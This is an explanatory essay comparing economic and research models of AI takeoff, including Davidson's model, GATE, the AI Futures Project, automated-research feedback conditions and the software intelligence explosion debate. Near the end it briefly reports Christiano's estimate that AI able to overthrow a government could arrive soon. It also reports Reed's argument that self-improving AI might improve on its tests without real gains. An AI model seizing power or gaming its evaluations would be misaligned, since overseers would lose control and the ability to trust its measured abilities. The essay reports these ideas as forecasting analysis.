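Davidson's dates for human-level AI are now outdated. The report's median was 2043, ten years earlier than Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave with the same training requirements, and the Full Takeoff Model's own page gave 2045. Computing and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), putting the newer data into the Full Takeoff Model, without changing its structure, moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in computing and algorithms would also shorten the time from 20% to 100%, unless companies had already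 devoted as many chips to training as they could.

### GATE and growth before full automation

Davidson assumes how quickly spending rises after people "wake up" to AI's potential. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment from its future returns. Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. If automation will bring large returns, the planner invests heavily years in advance.

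Adjustment costs slow this acceleration, because a dollar spent on chip factories in a rush adds less capacity than a dollar spent gradually. Limits on energy and hardware efficiency can also slow it, and users can add a fixed supply of land or natural resources to the model.

The planner divides effective compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running AI systems, which adds digital workers for tasks AI can already do. The extra output from either can pay for more chips and research, so growth can accelerate while people still do many of the tasks.

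How much growth accelerates depends on what happens to the people whose tasks AI takes over. *GATE* includes two extremes: they move smoothly to the remaining tasks, or they leave work for good. Suppose that in a simple economy the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, AI labor is practically unlimited on any task AI can do, and the automated share of tasks, f, rises from 20% to 50% over three years. If displaced workers move to other tasks, output is proportional to 1/(1−f)² and grows about 37% a year. If they stop working, output is proportional to 1/(1−f) and grows about 17% a year.

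Those are upper limits, because reaching them would require buildings and equipment to keep pace. But they show that growth could pass 30% a year while people still do half the tasks. Explosive growth would then come before human-level AI.

In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner has perfect foresight, which makes investment larger and earlier than it would be in practice. Users can add uncertainty about how much computing automation requires, which might make the planner invest more cautiously. They can also have the planner undervalue research, as private firms do when others benefit from their discoveries. *GATE* leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, which biases its results in the opposite direction from perfect foresight.

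Epoch AI also lists several simplifications that could matter more. The model leaves out shortages of training data. It ranks all tasks on one fixed scale of difficulty, without distinguishing manual from cognitive work, and no new tasks appear as AI takes over old ones. It therefore assumes that more effective compute is all it takes to get a robot that can repair a roof, which is a large assumption in a model of the whole economy. According to the AI Futures Project, human-level AI arrives in 2034 under *GATE*'s median settings.

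### The AI Futures Project and the figure of 18 months

The AI Futures Project's own model covers an AI company rather than the whole economy. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. The next is AI that also matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. At that point the company no longer needs human researchers. The later milestones are AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

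Coding becomes less of a constraint as AI improves, but even a company with unlimited programmers has a limited number of chips for experiments. The most important factor is whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the median inputs of December 2025, it improves too slowly, so if nothing else improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings became faster in 38% of the simulations. Growth in the supply of chips adds to progress in every case, so a takeoff could still be quick even if the feedback from taste is too weak to cause an explosion.

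In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on international agreements to pause AI, the Texas A&M economist Li Gan uses a takeoff of 18 months from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Gan cites the AI Futures Project for the figure, which comes from its August 2026 policy proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposal uses 1.5 years "for the sake of example" in a calculation of risk, and the number is not a result of the project's model.

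It is still close to the model's results. Gan reports that the project's published forecasts for this period, as of October 2026, had medians of 9 to 18 months. Their 90th percentiles ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so even forecasters who expect a fast takeoff leave a substantial chance of a slow one. The period also begins before human-level AI and ends after it, at least for cognitive work, so the time left after human-level AI is shorter than the full 18 months.

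Gan assumes that research capacity doubles every year and that AI at the end makes research ten times as productive as AI at the start. On those assumptions, Gan calculates that capability would take about 15 months to get halfway and three months to cover the other half. After more than a year of steady progress, an observer at the halfway point might expect another year of it.

### Evidence that the acceleration has begun

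In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR thought AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and adds that METR found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

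Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI contributed a 1.7-fold speed-up. Davidson guessed in 2023 that AI would speed up AI research about 1.8-fold once it had automated 40% of the cognitive tasks involved. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

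This is good evidence that acceleration starts before human-level AI, since people still did part of the research at Anthropic. The size of the effect is much less certain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and the estimate covers one company over about a year. A faster pace today also doesn't guarantee further acceleration.

The wider economy was much further from Davidson's 20% mark. Leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, growing about fourfold annually, according to the AI Futures Project. Another year at that rate would bring it to about $80 billion, less than 1% of the $10 trillion that Davidson associates with that mark. Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users, but hardly by a factor of a hundred. AI research has accelerated well ahead of the economy, as Davidson expected, and a model that treats all tasks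 alike would miss this.

### What simulations built on guesses can show

The forecasts have moved too much for anyone to rely on their dates. The AI Futures Project's earlier model put AI that outperforms the best human coders in 2027 or 2028, and its December 2025 successor moved the date to about 2032. Most of that delay came from changes to the model, including a bug fix, rather than new evidence about AI. Three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the forecasters expected AI to reach a more advanced milestone, matching the best human researchers, during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

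Changing one assumption can move the forecast by 20 months. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, adapts the project's model to separate two kinds of research taste, predicting which small experiments will work at full scale and judging whether a better test score reflects a real improvement. If AI gets better at both equally quickly, the forecast for AI that outdoes top experts is June 2027. If AI improves at the harder-to-measure skill only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Nobody has measured that rate well enough to choose between the two dates.

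Agreement between the models is also weaker support than it looks, because Davidson's model and *GATE* use the same method to estimate the computing that human-level AI needs, and all three models rely on effective compute. If data or physical experience limits AI more than computing does, all three could be wrong in the same direction. They are least reliable on the time between human-level AI and explosive growth. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor *GATE* claims to describe well what happens after AI research is fully automated. Kokotajlo trusts the project's own model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and thinks disputes over how to model takeoff currently matter more than better measurements of the inputs.

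Such models are more useful for working out what a belief implies. Davidson found it hard to produce a takeoff of more than ten years without assuming that human-level AI would have needed at least 10^38 operations to train with 2020 algorithms. Someone who expects the passage from 20% to 100% to take decades must therefore either believe that human-level AI is extremely hard to train or reject the framework, for instance because some tasks depend on data that more computing can't supply. Both positions are defensible, but they are more specific than a general expectation of slow change.

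Even the most aggressive of the project's forecasts, made less than three months before METR's report, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, and the median date for AI equal to the best human researchers became February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because this implied that AI's contribution was growing more slowly than in most of the remaining simulations.

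## The view that automated research sets off growth within years

Faster research at a few AI companies wouldn't necessarily speed up the rest of the economy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that automating AI research would be "enough" to do so, because the automated researchers would solve whatever still kept AI from automating everything else. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues test this claim with a growth model.

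In their finished 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and nothing else puts the economy exactly on the line between steady and accelerating growth. A little automation in other sectors then makes growth accelerate, as in their six-year simulation. They call growth "explosive" if its acceleration is self-sustaining, whatever the rate, so an economy growing 3% a year can meet the definition. Growth of 30% a year is a separate milestone that may come much later.

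### A loop that human labor lacks

The simplest version of the model has one technology, software, and a fixed stock of chips. AI does a share f of the research tasks and people do the rest. The ideas equation still applies, but research labor is now a mixture:

research labor = (people)^(1−f) × (AI labor)^f

AI labor is again software quality multiplied by computing power. A tenfold increase in AI labor raises research labor by 58% if AI does a fifth of the tasks, and tenfold if AI does all of them.

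Suppose software improves by 1%. AI labor then rises by 1%, research labor rises by f%, and in the long run software improves by a further f × r%, where r is the returns to research. If f is one half and r is one, the first 1% brings another 0.5%, which brings 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. The total is finite if f × r is below one, but if f × r is above one, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

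A better algorithm may make human researchers more productive, but it doesn't create more of them, so they can't form such a loop. Replacing them with AI changes growth even if the AI is no better at the job, because better software and more chips increase the supply of AI workers. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, wrote equations for this idea, in which AI labor speeds up the improvement of computers.

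### Software and hardware research

AI labor also depends on hardware. If chips deliver more computing per dollar, the same spending buys more AI workers, who can do research on both software and hardware. In the long run, an extra 1% of AI labor raises software quality by f_S × r_S% and hardware quality by f_H × r_H%, where S and H stand for software and hardware research. Because AI labor is the product of software and hardware, these percentage gains add together. Growth can therefore accelerate if f_S × r_S and f_H × r_H sum to more than one, even if neither exceeds one by itself.

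Research has had much higher returns in hardware than in software. The model is calibrated with r at about 1 for software and 5 for hardware. The hardware figure comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that chips improved by about 35% a year over several decades while research effort grew by about 7% a year. For technology in the economy as a whole, r is 0.32. At these values, doubling cumulative research effort doubles the quality of software, improves hardware 32-fold and improves general technology by 25%.

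Automating hardware research therefore accelerates growth the most. Automating a given share of tasks there adds five times as much to the feedback as automating the same share in the production of goods and services. The economists' own summary in World Commerce Review gives a factor of ten for this comparison, but on these numbers ten is roughly the ratio between hardware research and general research.

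AI companies, however, have started with software, which they control. Much of the work of improving chips happens at other firms, such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, and a good deal of it needs laboratories and factories. The past rate of return may also not last, since it reflects fifty years in which engineers could keep shrinking transistors.

### Output that pays for more AI workers

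The economic feedback loop already exists in a weak form. Higher output pays for more equipment, which raises output directly and also helps researchers. The 2025 slides by Davidson and colleagues contain enough numbers to calculate the loop's strength. An extra 1% of capital raises research input by 0.1%. Since ideas get harder to find, this raises technology by only 0.03% in the long run. Output then rises by about 0.05%, which pays for 0.05% more capital, a twentieth of the original increase.

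AI strengthens the loop, which involves no research, because output can now buy workers as well as tools. If AI does a share f_Y of the tasks in production, an extra 1% of AI labor raises production labor by f_Y%. Firms then invest in buildings and machinery to match, so output eventually rises by f_Y% too. If spending on chips stays a constant fraction of output, it also rises by f_Y% and buys f_Y% more AI labor.

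General research, meaning research on everything other than software and chips, adds to it. If AI does a share f_A of this research, an extra 1% of AI labor raises general technology by f_A × r_A%. Output rises by more, because a more productive economy also accumulates more machinery. If labor's share of income is 0.6, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7%.

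### Where the line lies

Adding the four effects gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

- **f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A** are the shares of human tasks that AI has taken over in production, software research, hardware research and general research.
- **r_S, r_H and r_A** are the returns to research on software (about 1), hardware (5) and general technology (0.32).
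- **α** is capital's share of income, so 1−α is labor's share (0.6).

The left-hand side is the percentage of new AI labor that an extra 1% of AI labor eventually brings about through all the loops together. With the calibrated values, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

If AI does the same share f of tasks in every sector, the left-hand side is 7.53f, which passes one when f reaches about 13%. The table shows the share needed when AI automates tasks in only some sectors.

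| Where AI does the tasks | Share of tasks needed to reach the line |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% |
| Production only | 100% |
| General research only | Out of reach, even at 100% |

Aschenbrenner's claim thus depends on the value of r_S. The 2025 slides list estimates of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. Automating all software research would be enough at 1.3 but not at 0.825.

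The condition depends less on r_S if AI also does a little work in the other sectors. Suppose AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in each other sector. Production then adds 0.05 to the sum, hardware research 0.25 and general research 0.03, so the sum exceeds one as long as r_S is above 0.67. Hardware research provides three quarters of the contribution from outside software. If r_H were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold for equal automation in all sectors would rise from 13% to 20% of tasks.

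The 13% threshold, which may seem implausibly low, depends on assuming an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. At that elasticity, a shortage of human work on the remaining tasks never cancels the benefit of more AI labor. With a lower elasticity, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks quickly for growth to keep accelerating.

Growth also rises considerably before the economy reaches the line. With equal automation in every sector, the model multiplies long-run growth by (1−f)/(1−7.53f). This factor is 1.5 when AI does 5% of tasks, 2.3 at 8%, 3.6 at 10% and 9 at 12%. World Commerce Review gives 8% as the share needed to double growth, which is more than halfway to the line. An economy slightly below the line and one slightly above it would look much the same for a long time.

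### The simulated dates

Davidson and colleagues simulate how soon a singularity would arrive, starting from recent trends in AI progress and raising the automated shares in a single step.

| Tasks AI does | Left-hand side of the condition | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 |
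| Everything | 7.53 | About 1 |

The last row is the closest to human-level AI, because in it AI does every task in the economy. It implies an interval of less than a year, since growth would pass 30% before the singularity. That is shorter than the 2 to 18 years from multiplying machine workers without speeding up research. The six-year case starts earlier, when people still do 95% of the work outside software.

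In the second and third rows, automating 20% of tasks everywhere leads to a singularity three years later than automating all software research and 5% of the rest, even though it creates stronger feedback loops. The likely reason is that software progress slows at first in the 20% case. The simulation starts with software improving at 110% a year, and with r_S at one, that pace can continue only if research labor also grows by 110% a year. People still do four fifths of the research in the 20% case, and their number can't grow nearly that fast. When AI does all the software research, better software supplies the extra labor.

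### What the dates assume

The starting pace of 110% a year is fast, but it has a basis in the data. Compounded continuously, it is a threefold improvement each year, which matches an estimate cited in World Commerce Review that the computing needed to train a model of given performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Other figures are lower. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 each year. Davidson's 2023 report used a twofold improvement each year.

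If every sector in the simulation started more slowly, the singularity would be delayed in proportion. At half the assumed pace, the dates would double to roughly 32, 18, 12 and 2 years. The delay would be smaller if only software started more slowly. In the six-year case, the singularity would arrive within seven years if software initially grew 2.5-fold a year, and within nine and a half if it initially doubled each year.

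Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that overall AI progress at Anthropic is going twice as fast, which suggests a faster start for the simulation. But the estimate already includes AI's help with research, so starting at the higher pace and then adding automation would count some of that help twice.

The simulations also use unrealistically high investment rates. The fraction of output invested doesn't appear in the condition, so lower investment doesn't change the threshold, but it delays the singularity because the economy adds chips more slowly. The delay matters even when AI does all software research, because software alone only reaches the threshold, and exceeding it requires growth in computing. The derivation in the 2025 slides also assumes that capital wears out completely each period, so the stock of machines and chips adjusts to output immediately.

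Each simulation raises automation once and then holds it fixed, but automation is rising quickly in AI research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a briefing from the AI governance research institute GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. An economy in which AI did 15% of all tasks would probably not stay at 15% for the next 16 years, so the 16-year estimate is probably too long. The six-year estimate doesn't include the time AI would take to go from doing part of software research to doing all of it.

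*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) replaces the jump with a share of automated tasks that rises as AI improves. Progress then helps research in two ways. Each chip does more work on the tasks AI can already do, and AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. The first effect is like adding more AI researchers of the same ability. Models that include only this effect imply that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the papers on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is implausible, which suggests that adding equally able AI researchers may achieve less than the simulations assume, though AI that also becomes more able could achieve more.

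Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues have tried to measure whether the feedback loop in AI research is already strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. By their calculation, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point, which they call a back-of-the-envelope figure based on AI engineers' reports of their own speed-up. By that estimate, AI research was below the 15% threshold in September 2026, though the gain per point had been rising.

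### Slow growth above the line

Even above the line, a singularity can be far off. Take a single technology whose growth rate is g at the start, and suppose that a 1% rise in the level of technology raises the growth rate by m%. When AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, m equals λ − β from the ideas equation. The time to the singularity is then

1/(g × m)

The table applies this to two starting rates, the one for software in the simulation and the historical one for chips.

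| m | Starting at 110% a year | Starting at 35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 2 years | About 6 years |
| 0.1 | About 9 years | About 29 years |
| 0.01 | About 91 years | About 286 years |

Technology has to improve a thousandfold before its growth rate doubles if m is 0.1, and about 10^30-fold if m is 0.01. In the second case it would surely reach some physical limit first, so a sum barely above 1 is no reason to expect an explosion at any date. If Anthropic's 26% held for all software research, AI would need to do only another 15% of hardware research to bring the sum to 1.01, but growth would be almost the same as at 0.99.

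Whether a singularity occurs also depends on the form of the equations. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A log(A), growth accelerates forever, but too gradually for technology to become infinite at any date. A few years of data on accelerating growth could hardly distinguish this equation from one with a singularity.

Growth can also be very fast without the sum exceeding one. If AI does all the work in production and none of the research, the sum is exactly one, but the self-replicating machines that Trammell and Korinek describe could still give growth of 40% a year if they were cheap enough. The cost of machine workers can therefore matter more to when growth reaches 30% than whether the sum exceeds one.

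In the six-year case, output responds weakly to AI because AI does only 5% of the tasks in production. If software improves threefold a year and the stock of computing grows 3.3-fold, as it has recently, AI labor grows about tenfold a year. Once machinery has caught up, that adds 12% a year to output, since 10^0.05 is 1.12. AI labor would have to grow a hundredfold every year to add 26%, which would bring total growth to about 30%. Even the 12% depends on the assumed elasticity of one. At an elasticity of one half, unlimited AI labor on 5% of the tasks would produce a one-time increase in output of about 11%.

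## The view that AI could leap ahead while the economy barely moves

AI software could improve a thousandfold inside an AI company without changing economic output much, as long as AI does only a small share of the work in the rest of the economy. Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI's abilities that comes from better algorithms running on a fixed stock of chips. They think it could carry AI far past human level within months of AI taking over AI research. Capability takeoff might then be nearly over before economic takeoff had begun, so a forecast of one would be a poor guide to the other.

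### A feedback loop that needs no factories

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue for this view in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume AI that could replace any remote employee doing AI research, and hold hardware constant from then on to see how far software alone could advance. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools that let a model act as an agent.

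The number of researchers would rise at once, because a company can run AI researchers on chips it already has. GovAI estimates that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided AI of that ability costs about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands. If research labor rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, research would go about 32 times faster, though a shortage of computing for experiments could keep the gain well below that.

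Whether the pace would keep rising after this jump depends on r. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between two trends: the computing needed to train a language model halves every eight months, and the cost of running one halves every four. They find that research effort has probably been doubling more slowly than software, so each doubling of effort has produced more than one doubling of software. If AI did the research, each doubling of software would then take less time than the last.

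A better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as it is ready, whereas a better chip needs a factory. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration if people did nothing to slow it:

| What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software only | 50% |
| Chip technology only | 65% |
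| Chip production only, using robots | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

The software loop is the fastest of these and the least certain. Chip production is more certain because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. But that requires an industrial expansion, which would show up in economic output.

### How fast and how far software could go

Suppose that AI does all the research, that λ is 1 and that β is 0.7, so r is about 1.43. Each doubling of software then raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%, and the next doubling takes 0.812 times as long. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into

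6 / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 32 months

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.891 times as long as the last and the total is about 55 months.

These totals are longer than the "months" that Eth and Davidson have in mind because the first doubling takes six months, the pace human researchers already achieve. If millions of AI researchers made progress eight times faster from the start, the first doubling would take about three weeks and the totals would fall to 4 and 7 months. The size of the initial jump can therefore matter more than the exact value of r. GovAI calculates that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9. With λ at 1 and r at 1.2, that requires a first doubling of about two months.

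Real progress would slow long before the end of such a series. With r at 1.43 and a first doubling of six months, the twentieth doubling would take three and a half days, but a large training run now takes three months or more. Researchers could keep improving a model between runs, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, though nobody knows how much either would help. Returns would also fall as software approached the limit of what the chips allow, so Forethought describes accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve.

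The level of that limit greatly affects how capable AI becomes but has little effect on the date. In the 32-month example, the first thousandfold improvement takes 28 months and the next takes less than four.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 model of how large the explosion would be includes a limit on how far software can improve. They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They measured years of progress at the recent pace, which includes the effect of growth in chips. They assumed that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, and that software could improve by roughly 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limit.

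The limit is the weakest of these inputs. Davidson obtained it by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's, and calls their answers especially speculative. Davidson accepts the criticism that the range is too narrow and that a wider one would give more weight to very large explosions.

### What would happen to output

Output might respond only slightly at first, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose the explosion leaves AI able to do all thinking work, which makes up half of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If firms hand over a twentieth of that work to AI in the first year and the displaced people move to other tasks, output rises by about 5%. If firms hand over all of it within ten years, output quadruples, or grows by about 15% a year. If the displaced people stop working instead, output only doubles, or grows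 by about 7% a year. In each case growth would be well above today's 3% a year but below 30%.

New inventions could add to this. But GovAI cautions that even AI that is generally better than people may not speed up technology much, because experiments take time to run, specialized materials need supply chains, and regulators need to give approval.

The explosion would nevertheless shorten one delay in the earlier calculations, the two and a half to nine years needed for the price of a machine worker to fall elevenfold. Software could cut the cost of the thinking part of the work by that much in fewer than four doublings, or about two months in the four-month case above. Robots, buildings and power plants would remain expensive, and firms would still have to reorganize. Output could lag far behind AI's abilities for as long as that took, and then rise faster than it would have without the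 explosion.

### More AI researchers or better ones

The examples so far measure software by efficiency, so they describe Ord's "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but no more able. Forethought defines capability improvements as AI doing new things or doing existing tasks more competently, and thinks these may have contributed more than efficiency gains. Companies can also turn efficiency gains into capability improvements by spending the savings from cheaper training on a larger model, which usually has new abilities.

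The task model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* draws the line differently. Capability is only the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and doing those tasks better counts as efficiency, because it gets more research out of each chip. Every task is necessary. With chips and human researchers fixed, a software intelligence explosion requires both

λη/β > 1  and  λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

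- **η (eta)** is the percentage by which a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency.
- **μ (mu)** is the percentage by which the same rise shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.
- **σ (sigma)** is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, 0.61 in the main estimate.

Learning new tasks can't make up for a lack of progress in efficiency, or vice versa. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labor on them raises research capacity about sixfold at most, because people remain the limit on the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold, so the limit rises quickly, but only if AI keeps learning new tasks. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company spreads the same chips over more work. If those chips supply as much labor as the human researchers do, research capacity can at most double, even if AI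 can do every task.

The paper then estimates the two conditions from recent trends. For efficiency, it combines the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with three estimates based on training. By this combined estimate, efficiency improves 2.5-fold each year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold, which puts the left-hand side of the efficiency condition at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

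The capability estimate passes the threshold easily, at 3.45. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of its growth to software. It infers from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. That inference is a stretch because it assumes that only the length of research tasks makes them hard to automate. Choosing what to study may be hard for AI even if it takes a person little time.

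Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs. The paper warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are so noisy. Efficiency is the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations, and learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

These results make evidence on AI's efficiency more important than evidence on its capability, which is probably growing fast enough already. AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out, such as Anthropic's 26%, but those mostly reflect capability. Figures on efficiency are scarcer, and existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. In the model, people always keep a shrinking share of the tasks, so an explosion could start before AI can do all the research, the point at which Eth and Davidson begin. But the model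 counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing for training or experiments would prevent an explosion.

### Good at algorithms and poor at most paid work

A laboratory might produce AI that is very good at improving algorithms but mediocre at most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to improve algorithms "narrow" ability and the ability to do economically valuable work "broad" ability. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow ability feeds back into research, so algorithmic progress can accelerate while broad ability and output do not.

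How fast broad ability improves depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 15% faster but cuts the carry-over by 19%. Broad ability then improves about 7% more slowly after each doubling (1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93), even while algorithmic progress in the laboratory is explosive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the carry-over might shrink in this way if practical work needs data that the laboratory lacks.

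They think the narrow side could include other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. GovAI makes a similar distinction. An AI agent can change a training method and soon measure whether it helped, whereas biology may depend on experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job.

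Even the acceleration in algorithms could be short. If two stages of training use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that stage comes to need no computing at all. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences between the parts of AI research to cause "growth spurts" that end when the less-improved part limits further progress.

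### Whether broad ability needs wide deployment

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the shortage of practical data is the decisive problem. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed argues that AI that improved itself against tests in a sealed data center would get better at the tests and appear to approach superintelligence without doing so.

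Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practice. The internet contains programmers' actual work, but for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice, and "there is no Github for closing a Series B," a round of investment in a young company. Learning more from each example doesn't help where there are no examples. Reed doubts that simulations can supply the missing examples, because researchers can't tell whether a simulation of a job is accurate without access to the job. Some of the information doesn't exist in advance, because customers reveal what they want only when someone offers it to them.

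If Reed is right, AI's abilities can't get far ahead of the economy. Companies would have to put AI to work in one industry after another to make it broadly capable, and output would respond along the way. Reed allows for one alternative, in which AI companies recreate parts of the economy themselves. This is already happening on a modest scale. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires experts to build simulated workplaces where AI can practice their jobs. AI agents are starting to speed up that work.

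Ege Erdil, who coauthored the case that replacing labor is enough for explosive growth, also doubts the software route. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that this route requires AI to advance by many orders of magnitude on fixed chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil put the chance of that at 10–20% over the next three years, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil had expected human-level AI to take another three decades, so the forecast has moved much closer even without a software explosion.

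Patel's view has shifted further. Reed lists Patel among those who thought that an intelligence explosion would need broad deployment, and until late summer 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Those models are about six years apart, so this forecast falls between Davidson and Houlden's two cases.

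One reason Patel gives is that general ability can be measured in ways that are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Another is that learning methods prove useful beyond their first use. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images. Patel also helped run a study of progress since 2019 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Better data explained more of that progress than better model designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating new text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

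Reed also believes better data explains most past gains, so the two disagree about who can produce the data for the rest. Patel's study is good evidence for subjects that people have written about at length. It is weaker for work that leaves no written record, because there is nothing to filter. The transformer is also a mixed precedent, since the same design served many fields but needed data from each.

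A software explosion might be dangerous without reaching every field. Paul Christiano, who proposed the test based on doublings of output, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that AI trained entirely inside a data center could still have abilities that people would have little chance of competing with. He gave a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Takeoff, as measured by output, might not even have started by then.

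The two sides would disagree less if the laboratory produced AI that learns new work quickly. Kokotajlo expects today's inefficiency with data to disappear soon after AI research is automated, leaving AI that can learn flexibly from many kinds of experience. Reed replies that researchers need varied real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. But if they found a good method without those problems, AI would need far less deployment to become broadly able. A thousand copies that each spent a week in a job and pooled what they learned would have 19 years of experience between them.

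## The view that weak links stretch the interval to decades

Even AI with very broad abilities may raise output only modestly while some necessary work still depends on people. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have made the most detailed case for this view. They measured how much automation contributed to US growth over about 70 years, built a growth model on the results and used it to project future growth. They warn that the numbers in their March 2026 draft may change, and some have since.

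### Why unlimited output of one task has a limited effect

In their model every task is necessary, and either people or machines can do it. Total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.3, their main value, the inner exponent is −2.33 and the outer one is −0.43. A plentiful task then adds almost nothing to the sum and a scarce task adds a lot, and the larger the sum, the lower the output.

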